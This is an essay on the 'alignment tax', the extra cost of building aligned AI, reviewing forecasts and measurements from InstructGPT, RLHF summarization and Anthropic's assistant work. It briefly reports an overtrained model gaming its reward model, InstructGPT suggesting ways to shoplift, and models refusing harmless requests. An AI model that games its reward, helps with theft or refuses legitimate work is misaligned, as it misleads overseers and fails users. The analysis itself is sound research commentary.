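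He supported this mainly with comparisons to other fields. He said that NASA has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and that surgeons probably need at least 50% longer to operate on a human than they would for an equally complicated operation on a large plant, if killing the plant 10% of the time were acceptable. Yudkowsky also argued that a team without a deep understanding of its system cannot know which part will nearly fail, so it has to overengineer everything. His list of likely delays includes extra monitoring, long conversations with the AI before each deployment, and human approval of every major action. He added that people habitually underestimate software projects, and that AI problems in particular tend to be harder than they look.

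The comparisons make a substantial delay plausible, but they don't establish the 50% figure. Yudkowsky took them from fields where failure has unusually serious consequences, and several describe systems that engineers build and review part by part. He thought a careful project would have to do without very large neural networks in many places because nobody could see clearly enough what the networks were doing. On that assumption, alignment would be slow. Christiano's approach to prosaic alignment was an attempt to avoid giving up those networks.

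Wei Dai, who had often debated these questions with Christiano online, also doubted that AI could be aligned to complex human values without extra effort. He argued that an aligned AI would be more complex than an unaligned one, and so would take more work to design, code, maintain and secure. An attacker could target the human controller at the center of an aligned system, or the process that works out what people value. Each new version would risk losing the alignment. He gave no figure, but his argument suggests that the extra work would recur with every generation of systems, as well as delaying the first.

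The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was more optimistic. In an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he partially endorsed the case for expecting AI to be safe by default, and he had more faith than MIRI that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up. That is close to Christiano's guess in *Scalable AI control*. If problems appear early and developers fix them as part of making a product work, a careful project may have little measurable disadvantage, because a careless one would have to fix them too.

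These forecasts differ partly in what they measure. Yudkowsky measured calendar time, and Wei Dai was thinking of complexity and the resources it consumes. Christiano's range of 10% to double concerned how much overhead society could tolerate, not how much would be needed. Yudkowsky's 50% delay could be tolerable with one cautious project but disastrous in a race between projects a few months apart.

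### Is the rule too demanding?

A reader who commented on Christiano's February 2017 post, *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, objected that his requirements are very hard to satisfy and don't seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano wanted to aim for something known to be sufficient, and to weaken the aim only after finding a fundamental obstacle. The commenter thought researchers might never find one even if it existed. They could spend several years trying to build provably robust systems, neither succeeding nor proving the task impossible, while every AI that developers actually trained turned out to be robust enough. Much of the work would then have been useless.

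In the post, Christiano answered a slightly different complaint, that the requirements might be impossible to meet. He replied much as he had to MIRI's doubts about prosaic alignment, and added that he had not yet seen a fundamental obstruction. If there was one, he argued, understanding it in detail would let researchers concentrate on the important part of the problem. According to a sympathetic account of his views, his experience of technical research had also led him to think that almost every problem is either tractable or impossible for a good reason. If so, a researcher who keeps alternating between proposing solutions and looking for reasons they fail should eventually learn something.

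None of this shows that the requirements are necessary, but Christiano didn't need to show that, since he had already guessed that doing nothing special would work. The dispute is about how researchers should spend their time. The commenter was pessimistic about finding obstacles by conceptual thinking, but held this opinion loosely, because conceptual thinking had been very important in a few cases. Wei Dai doubted that anyone would find a fundamental reason why efficient aligned AIs can't be built, because he thought they almost certainly exist among all possible designs. He expected aligned AIs to take more time and resources than unaligned ones for many messy reasons, and he thought a proof that one approach fails would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

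Wei Dai's argument is a serious problem for the rule. If the difficulty is a large number of modest costs, a researcher can search for years and find neither a cheap solution nor a clean impossibility proof. The rule still makes sense for some researchers, because a cheap method would be extremely valuable if one exists. It makes less sense for a whole field, because nobody would then work on methods that cost 30% more and might be good enough under a treaty or a licensing law. Wei Dai likewise wanted Christiano's program to continue while others pursued approaches that didn't depend on the same conditions.

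### What would count as evidence

A research rule can be more or less useful, but not true or false. This one gains support if people who follow it produce methods that developers adopt, or if they identify an obstacle precisely enough for governments to tell which systems need special treatment. It loses support if years of such work produce neither, especially if methods the rule would have excluded prove good enough in practice.

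Testing a cost forecast requires comparing an aligned system with its unaligned baseline, including development time. Yudkowsky's claim is about artificial general intelligence, so results from smaller systems can only make it more or less plausible. It would become less plausible if careful teams kept finishing at about the same time as careless ones on increasingly difficult projects, and more plausible if they fell further behind. InstructGPT's success is evidence of this kind, showing that one kind of alignment was cheap for one kind of system. The result applies more strongly to systems that closely resemble InstructGPT.

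Testing the conditional forecast requires different cases, in which a safety measure was costly and the developer was free to drop it. The forecast gains support if developers usually drop such measures or weaken them until they cost little, and loses support if they keep them for years while less careful rivals take their customers. A measure that a regulator enforces doesn't test the forecast. If customers are willing to pay extra for the safer product, the measure may have no net cost to the developer, and the case counts against the premise that buyers overlook safety.

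A cheap success leaves the conditional forecast where it was. Let *F* be the conditional forecast. People who accept *F* expect developers to keep a useful method that costs almost nothing, and so do people who reject it. In terms of probabilities,

$$\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{cheap}, F)}{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{cheap}, \text{not } F)} \approx 1,$$

and an observation that is equally likely either way gives no reason to change one's mind. If someone predicts that a shop will lose its customers when it doubles its prices, a good year at the old prices proves nothing about the prediction.

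Counting cheap successes doesn't solve this problem, because developers select which methods stay in use. If they try expensive methods and abandon them without saying so, the methods still in use will mostly be cheap. Outsiders may then conclude that alignment is cheap in general, but they would see the same pattern whether or not it is. To tell the two cases apart, they would need to know which methods developers considered, what each would have cost, and which ones developers gave up.

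## What counts as a cost and how it is measured

Researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned baseline an alignment tax, or sometimes a safety tax. It can take the form of worse performance, more work and expense, or delay, and measuring one of these may give no information about the others. The result also depends on the baseline, since the same model can show a loss against one and a gain against another.

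### Where the term comes from

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from a talk Christiano gave at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky, who had estimated on an Arbital page in February 2017 how much longer a careful project would take than a careless one. In the talk, Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and one that is competent or intelligent. The tax is what he gives up if he insists on alignment. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea, and it credits Christiano with making the term popular.

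LessWrong's *Alignment tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, computation and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI.

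Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, paying it could mean persuading individual developers to bear the cost, or helping groups of developers coordinate so that they all bear it. Researchers can reduce the tax by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align, or by making other existing algorithms easier to align. The competitiveness requirement is a demand to reduce the tax, though any reduction also makes the tax easier to pay.

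The term "alignment tax" narrowed as machine-learning researchers adopted it. In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues used it to mean a loss of ability, which they wanted to avoid because it encourages people to use unaligned models that are more capable at the tasks in question. Wiktionary defines the term the same way. A paper that reports no alignment tax in this sense has usually found that test scores held up, though the method may have taken a year to develop.

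### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike set out a broader classification in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022). A performance tax is any loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release. Leike credited the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of counting delay separately.

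A method can have a low cost of one kind and a high cost of another. Six months of testing may leave every answer unchanged but give a rival six months of sales. A filter that blocks any mention of explosives might take an afternoon to write but would make the model nearly useless to a mining engineer.

Two other researchers had made similar distinctions in 2020. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares an AI system with its competitors on performance, cost and date. Cost competitiveness covers what it takes to build the system, operate it, or both, and date competitiveness depends on how soon developers can create it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses two categories. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing all of that lead. It is performance competitive if the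 finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

| What the developer or user loses | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished system does its tasks less well | Performance tax | Performance competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
| The system takes more money, staff or computation to build | Development tax | Cost competitiveness | Training competitiveness |
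| The system arrives later | Time-to-deployment tax | Date competitiveness | Training competitiveness |
| The system costs more to run | Performance tax, measured as extra computation | Cost competitiveness | No separate category |

The two accounts of competitiveness agree about performance and differ mainly over running costs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, a commenter, evidently Hubinger, suggested that training competitiveness roughly combined cost and date. Someone replied that this would fail if operating the system turned out to be an important part of its cost, but expected the cost of creating AI to matter much more for who controls the future. Another comment argued that a developer can sustain a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, and gave the example of approval-directed agents, which might need human feedback long after deployment.

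Building costs are easier to bear partly because a developer can spread them over a larger project. Leike thought most of the work on InstructGPT would have been about the same for a model ten times smaller or larger. Such a fixed cost meets Christiano's sublinear criterion, since its share of the total shrinks as models grow. But Leike also expected today's techniques to stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so the cost of aligning one generation may be a poor guide to the cost of aligning the next.

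Whether delay, price or performance matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagined a scenario in which an AI system that reaches a certain level improves so rapidly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy over several decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, and the systems that combine low cost with high performance win.

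### The choice of baseline

The usual measure of a performance tax is the difference between two scores on the same tests:

$$\text{tax} = S(\text{baseline}) - S(\text{aligned model}).$$

A positive result means that the aligned model does worse. A negative one is an alignment bonus.

Suppose that a developer has trained an assistant to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. On a test of 100 harmless requests, it completes 70 to the users' satisfaction. The developer can compare it with three other versions of the same model. (All the scores are invented.)

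| Baseline | Baseline's score | Assistant's score | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base model, given only the request | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| Base model, given a carefully written prompt with examples | 55 | 70 | −15 |
| Assistant trained only to be helpful | 75 | 70 | +5 |

The developer can therefore report a large bonus, a modest bonus or a small tax without changing the assistant. The result also depends on the choice of test. On translation, where a few examples make the task clear, a well-prompted base model might beat the assistant, and the middle row would show a tax too.

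People who disagree about whether alignment is costly are sometimes using different rows of this table. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, and takes this as evidence against the idea of a tax. A commenter replied that the model would probably become more capable still if developers told their raters to prefer helpful responses and ignore harmlessness, and concluded that the lowest possible tax is zero.

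The commenter's conclusion follows if the baseline is the best system that a developer indifferent to alignment would build. Such a developer will use any technique that makes the product better, including alignment techniques. A bonus can then appear only if the developer would not have known about the technique or would not have tried it. That may well have been true of RLHF for a time, since alignment researchers did much of the early work on it.

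The right baseline also depends on what counts as alignment. By Christiano's definition, training a model to do what its user wants is itself alignment, so an assistant trained only to be helpful is not an unaligned system. The cost of assistant training as a whole is measured against the best product a developer could make without it, which means at least a well-prompted base model. The helpful-only assistant is the right baseline for a narrower question, the cost of adding refusals and other safeguards to a product that is already helpful. An unprompted base model is a poor baseline for both, because few customers would use one to get work done.

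A baseline must also be capable of the task. Hubinger made this point about reinforcement learning in complex environments, which could be much more expensive than simple language modeling. He argued that the lower cost of language modeling would be irrelevant if it weren't enough to build anything powerful. Careless developers would have to pay for reinforcement learning too, so the expense would not count as a cost of alignment.

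Published definitions do not always match the accompanying experiments. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's. However, it reports results for "Instruct" versions of the Qwen and Llama models, which had already been through assistant training. Its experiments therefore measure the tax from further safety training and leave out whatever the models gained or lost when they first became assistants.

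Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, study models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They define the "safety tax" as how far reasoning performance falls below that of the model before safety training, and count any improvement as a tax of zero. For individual training steps, they use a second baseline, the same model after a step that trains it on reasoning alone. If a model scores 60 before training, 62 after training on safety and reasoning together, and 65 after training on reasoning alone, the tax is zero by the first baseline and 3 points by the second. The second better reflects the competitive cost of safety, because a rival that ignored safety would have trained its model up to 65.

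### Converting lost performance into computation

It is not obvious how much a 5-point difference on a test matters. Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra computation the aligned model needs at inference time to match the baseline. If it needs *T*% more computation, the tax is *T*%.

One way to spend the computation is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses to a request and a person or program picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the baseline uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%. If the model needs *n* samples on a share *f* of its tasks and one sample on the rest, then

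$$T = (1-f)\cdot 1 + f \cdot n - 1 = f\,(n-1).$$

Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10% and put the tax at 40%. But the baseline also needs one sample for each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra and the tax is 30%. (Counting all the samples in his first example would have given 200%.)

The conversion can exaggerate or understate a loss. Suppose the baseline solves 80% of a set of problems and the aligned model solves 75%. Suppose also that the aligned model's attempts are independent and that a perfect checker picks out correct answers without using extra compute. Giving the model a second attempt at 27% of the problems, chosen at random, closes the gap, so the 5-point loss becomes a tax of about 27%. If the checker runs after the first attempt, the developer can retry only the problems the model got wrong. About 7 retries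 per 100 problems then close the gap, which lowers the tax to about 7%.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialized agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1% of tasks, the total cost rises by only 9%. But the developer has to identify the dangerous tasks in advance, and misidentifying them could remove most of the benefit.

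Extra samples don't always recover what a model has lost. If it refuses a request every time, more attempts won't help, and the tax for that request is infinite. Converting lost performance into cost is also unreliable when the gap is large. A commenter on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, evidently Christiano, usually treated cost and performance as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead". He thought this worked best in steps of about 10%, because it is hard to imagine how anyone would sensibly spend a thousand times more on a technology. The reply was that how much performance is worth depends on the situation. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradual economic transition, or to a hundredth in a conflict decided by clever strategy.

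### When a large tax is tolerable

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. If several companies have equally capable pretrained models, customers who care about a particular ability have reason to choose a company whose alignment work has not reduced it. A company that is 10% more expensive could also lose many customers in the long run, especially if they can easily switch APIs. He added that a monopolist would have reasons to avoid the tax too, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

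Leike gave no data on how customers respond to a 10% difference, and a company whose product is better in other respects might keep its customers. His view is compatible with Christiano's guess that even a doubling of cost might be tolerable, because Christiano was thinking of a society that coordinates, while Leike was describing companies under no common rule.

Leike was much less worried about performance taxes on AI systems that do alignment research. These systems don't have to win customers from a rival, and he thought developers ought to share the results anyway. Suppose a new AI system costs 100 units to develop, and the computation for its automated alignment research would cost 1 unit without a tax. A 1,000% tax adds 10 units, so the research costs 11 units, or 11% of the development cost. A company might easily afford this even if it could not survive an elevenfold increase in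 the price of its product.

The example depends on there being little research to do. If that research cost 20 units before tax, the same tax would raise its cost to 220, more than twice the cost of developing the system. The tax also has to stay roughly stable. Leike warned that if it were much higher for the next generation of systems, the costs would compound. At 10,000%, even the example's 1 unit of research would cost 101 units.

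He also considered a case in which researchers need to find only one solution, which then works for AI systems of any capability. The tax is then affordable if the total cost, including the tax, is less than humanity can raise in time. If the work would cost \$1 billion without a tax and \$50 billion is available, a tax of 1,000% is affordable because it brings the total to \$11 billion, but a tax of 10,000% is not, because it brings the total to \$101 billion. *Safety tax functions* treats both of Leike's cases as versions of a tax that varies with capability. The tax eventually disappears if researchers find a lasting solution, but continues indefinitely if safety requires a constant share of spending.

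On this basis Leike concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for alignment research. He did not extend this tolerance to delay, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, developers have to slow down or pause, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem. A performance tax can also cause delay, since extra computation saves time only when the work can run in parallel. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, a less capable research system may take longer however much its developer spends.

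## The small assistant preferred to a much larger raw model

The best-known evidence that alignment can make a model more competitive comes from the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, in which labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter assistant to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training a model to do what people asked seemed to improve it more than making it a hundred times larger. The strength of this evidence depends on what the labelers were comparing and on which prompts.

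### An earlier result with summaries

OpenAI had found something similar two years before. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Christiano led the team, which used the same RLHF steps that InstructGPT later followed. Labelers compared each model's summaries with those supplied by the posts' writers. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a model about ten times as large, with supervised training alone, 43% of the time.

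In one respect this was a fairer comparison than the later one with GPT-3, because the researchers had trained the larger model for the task too. Length complicated the result, since labelers liked longer summaries and the feedback models learned to write about as much as the limit allowed. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, correcting for length lowered the win rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model from 70% to 65%. Length also explained only about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

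Stiennon and colleagues also varied the KL penalty to test what happens when training pushes too hard against the reward model. Labelers liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavy training, and eventually a higher predicted reward went with a worse summary, so the method worked only if the developer stopped in time. When a man asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, an overtrained model began its summary of his post "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

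The procedure was not especially cheap. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days), and labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The team could not afford to check whether spending the same money on well-written example summaries would have worked as well. OpenAI still judged the procedure more cost-effective than scaling up, at least for specific tasks. InstructGPT extended it to almost anything a customer might ask for.

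### How OpenAI ran the comparison

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The last of the three training stages needed only prompts, because the reward model scored the outputs.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
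| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The customers' prompts came from people using an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The test set contained about 3,200 prompts from the same source, all written by customers who had not contributed to the training data.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, a set of worked examples placed before the customer's request. The paper's text gives no such percentage for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. However, the researchers also compared every model with a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only instruction tuning, and the small InstructGPT beat this common opponent more often than GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot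 prompt.

The models might have learned only the tastes of the 40 or so original labelers. To check, OpenAI hired more labelers from the same agencies. These new labelers had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test that the original group had passed, but they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The result therefore probably didn't depend on a few individuals, though a wider public might have had different preferences. The labelers also had to guess what each customer wanted, since they saw only the prompt.

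They liked InstructGPT partly for its accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing an article, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did not share every gain, though. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

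### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 of them. Instruction tuning the largest model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%.

These figures exclude experimental runs, the reward model, researchers' salaries and the labelers' pay. Leike guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, though by the end of 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good assistant in three months by reusing data and code. So the total cost was several times that of the computation alone, and for a company in a close race the nine months might have mattered more than the money.

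The computation a model needs to produce a word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the 1.3-billion-parameter assistant needs less than 1% as much as GPT-3. If a developer's customers were equally happy with the smaller model, the savings could quite quickly cover the cost of training it.

### The scores that fell

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues at first trained only for reward, with the KL penalty, and scores fell on four public tests. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday events. The fourth test was translation from French into English.

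Their remedy was to mix in ordinary next-token prediction, which adds one more term to the quantity that the model maximizes:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(z)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and *z* is text drawn from GPT-3's original training data. The term is large when the model still predicts such text well, and the constant γ sets how much this counts. InstructGPT is the version with this term. All the scores below are on scales that run to 100, and each test appears with and without worked examples in the prompt.

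| Test | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF without ordinary text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
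| Translation, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

Mixing in ordinary text turned the loss on HellaSwag into a small gain and removed the loss on SQuAD when the prompt contained examples. Translation scores stayed three to five points below GPT-3's. The worst remaining loss was on DROP without examples, where the largest InstructGPT scored little more than half as much as GPT-3. It also scored below a raw GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 17.7.

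The big assistant is unlikely to have become worse at reading than a raw model less than a hundredth of its size. DROP is scored by how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a model that replies in a full sentence loses points even when it is right. Part of the loss may therefore be a change of style. Giving the model examples, which show how short an answer should be, shrinks the gap with GPT-3 from 12 points to 2, which fits this explanation.

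The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, raising the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its usual value. This lowered the reward considerably and still did not restore the scores. Mixing in ordinary text hardly affected labelers' preferences, but it doubled the training time. The 60 petaflop/s-days already include this extra compute, so OpenAI avoided most of the performance tax by accepting a small development tax. Leike noted that assistant training has sometimes raised benchmark scores in other model families.

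### Why training on academic tasks did worse

FLAN, like InstructGPT, is a language model trained to follow instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021) made it by training a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets, which they rewrote as instructions with ten wordings for each dataset. To test it on a type of task, such as translation, they left every dataset of that type out of training. With the best wording for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt.

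*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar model, T0, which has only 11 billion parameters but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types T0 had not been trained on. The comparison measured accuracy rather than preference, so T0 is a better example than InstructGPT of a small model outperforming a much larger one at the task itself. GPT-3 was again given no examples in its prompt.

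The gains from this kind of training were uneven. Wei and colleagues found that it lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. It also helped on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does. In October 2022 Google used the method to train PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on about 1,800 tasks. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, scored higher on average than PaLM.

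To compare these approaches with their own, Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN collection and, separately, on an extended version of the T0 collection, using about 900,000 examples from each. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt.

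The researchers gave two explanations. First, academic datasets concentrate on tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Practice in labeling movie reviews as positive or negative does little to prepare a model to write a story about a bear who makes friends with a seal. Second, academic datasets contain less variety than real customers' requests.

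InstructGPT also had the advantage of being tested under conditions similar to its training. Its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, and labelers from the same team supplied its feedback and judged the results. The fairest conclusion is that training a model on the requests people make improves its responses to those requests, which is useful but has little to do with alignment in particular.

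### What a preference shows

A weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one if it attempts what the user wants more often. As an invented example, suppose that GPT-3 attempts what the user wants on half of all prompts and does a good job on 80% of those, so it satisfies the user 40% of the time. A small assistant that attempts what the user wants on 95% of prompts and does a good job on only half of those satisfies the user 47.5% of the time.

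The test scores suggest that something like this happened. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored far below GPT-3 on all four of the tests above, by more than 20 points on HellaSwag. Anyone who needed a translation would have done better with GPT-3. But the example does not explain everything, because labelers also preferred the small assistant when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which should have made the task clear. Either GPT-3 still failed fairly often to do what was asked, or the labelers liked other things the assistant had learned, such as its tone or the form of its answers.

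The choice of prompts also favored the small model. A short story or a list of ideas can be good enough without much knowledge or reasoning, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters can write fluently. The larger model might have won if the prompts had been legal questions or programming problems.

People may also write differently for a model that follows instructions, which would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. To address this objection, Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Many of these were openings for the model to continue, such as an unfinished sentence about the name of the next Star Wars movie. The results were much the same, which answers the objection about the style of the prompts but not the one about their difficulty.

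A separate experiment on summaries gave more modest results. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human-written ones 19% of the time and InstructGPT's only 35% of the time. A model trained specifically for summaries, with the help of only 100 pieces of written feedback, was preferred 51% of the time.

### What the comparison left out

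The training did not aim to make InstructGPT refuse harmful requests. Labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and reversed that order only in the final evaluations. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions of the same sort, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

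Results on toxic language followed the same pattern. InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about as much when the prompt gave no such instruction, and more when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text. The win rates therefore measure the performance lost by training a model to follow instructions, and almost none of the performance lost by training it to decline them. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike likewise noted that the 1.3-billion-parameter result does not account for content restrictions, which could add a performance tax if the model turns down legitimate requests.

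GPT-3 was also a weak baseline, and a few-shot prompt lowered InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, that is a drop from 1.73 to 0.90, or about half of InstructGPT's advantage. Two researchers spent an hour each finding the prompt. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that much of the gap could be closed with little effort.

The model with instruction tuning alone was a tougher comparison, and a developer could produce it with a small fraction of the computation. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to this model about 73% of the time, so the human comparisons and reinforcement learning added something that demonstrations had not. Nobody tested InstructGPT against the true unaligned baseline, which would surely have included some training on what customers wanted.

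### A better investment, or capability work?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They wrote that, for the time being, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. They also called their results good news for RLHF as a technique with a low alignment tax.

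Within those limits, the conclusion is reasonable. OpenAI had spent a great deal on GPT-3 and hardly anything on making it easy to use, so the first efforts to do that were likely to help a lot. But feedback doesn't replace size. In the earlier work on summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one, and a company with enough money would want a larger model as well as feedback training.

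A common objection is that all this is really capability work. OpenAI had a product that was awkward to use, improved it with customers' data, and found that customers liked it better. A company with no interest in alignment would have wanted the same improvement. If that is right, the low cost of InstructGPT only confirms the undisputed point that developers will pay to make their products better.

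Ouyang and colleagues touched on this in a footnote. They acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but said the companies do so to get good performance on their own uses, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. This is a weak defense, because the purpose of the training changes neither its cost nor the resulting model. Christiano's definition provides a better one, because under it this training counts as alignment even if it is also good for sales.

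Both descriptions fit the same training, so the dispute is mostly about what its success implies. RLHF met the competitiveness requirement for assistants in 2022, in a case where alignment also served commercial interests. Training a model to refuse a paying customer's requests is a harder case. Ouyang and colleagues left that to later work, and warned that a model trained to refuse some instructions might also refuse harmless ones.

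## Abilities lost and gained in assistant training

InstructGPT lost points on some reading and translation tests, and mixing ordinary text into its training recovered many of them. Anthropic tested for the same kind of loss across a wider range of model sizes and found large losses in small models and little or none in big ones. Later results for average test scores mostly fit that pattern. But an average can stay the same while particular abilities improve or decline, and it doesn't measure some effects of assistant training, such as a change in how far a user can trust a model's confidence.

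### Model size

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first tried a method that involves no training. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and put them before the user's request. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt lowered small models' scores on coding and other tests, presumably because the added text disrupted their responses, but it had little effect on larger models' scores.

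A prompt of that length probably filled most of these models' 8,192-token context window. Askell and colleagues removed the prompt by context distillation, which trains a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it gave with it. The model then behaves much as if the conversations were always in the prompt.

A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained with RLHF with their base models. It used seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Small models became much worse after training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. The exception was TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory, where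 even the large models did not improve.

Bai and colleagues called the improvements alignment bonuses, and said that the answer to whether alignment training harms large models' capabilities seemed to be "an almost-categorical no". The results support the claim of no harm better than the claim of a bonus. With a few examples in the prompt, the base models matched the assistant-trained ones, so the large base models could already do these tasks and mainly needed to be shown what the task was. Both the tax and the bonus are roughly zero when measured against a well-prompted base model.

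That is still a good result, because Bai and colleagues did not mix ordinary text into the training as OpenAI had. When they applied RLHF on ordinary conversation to models that had already had extra training on computer code, the models' programming scores rose. Large models also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the smallest InstructGPT's score had fallen slightly, and the larger the model, the more it improved.

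In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw wrong conclusions about larger ones. The warning applies to much of the later evidence, which comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also applies to their own results, because their largest model had 52 billion parameters and larger ones exist.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of school, university and professional exams. Their average scores were almost identical, though the RLHF version did better on some exams and worse on others.

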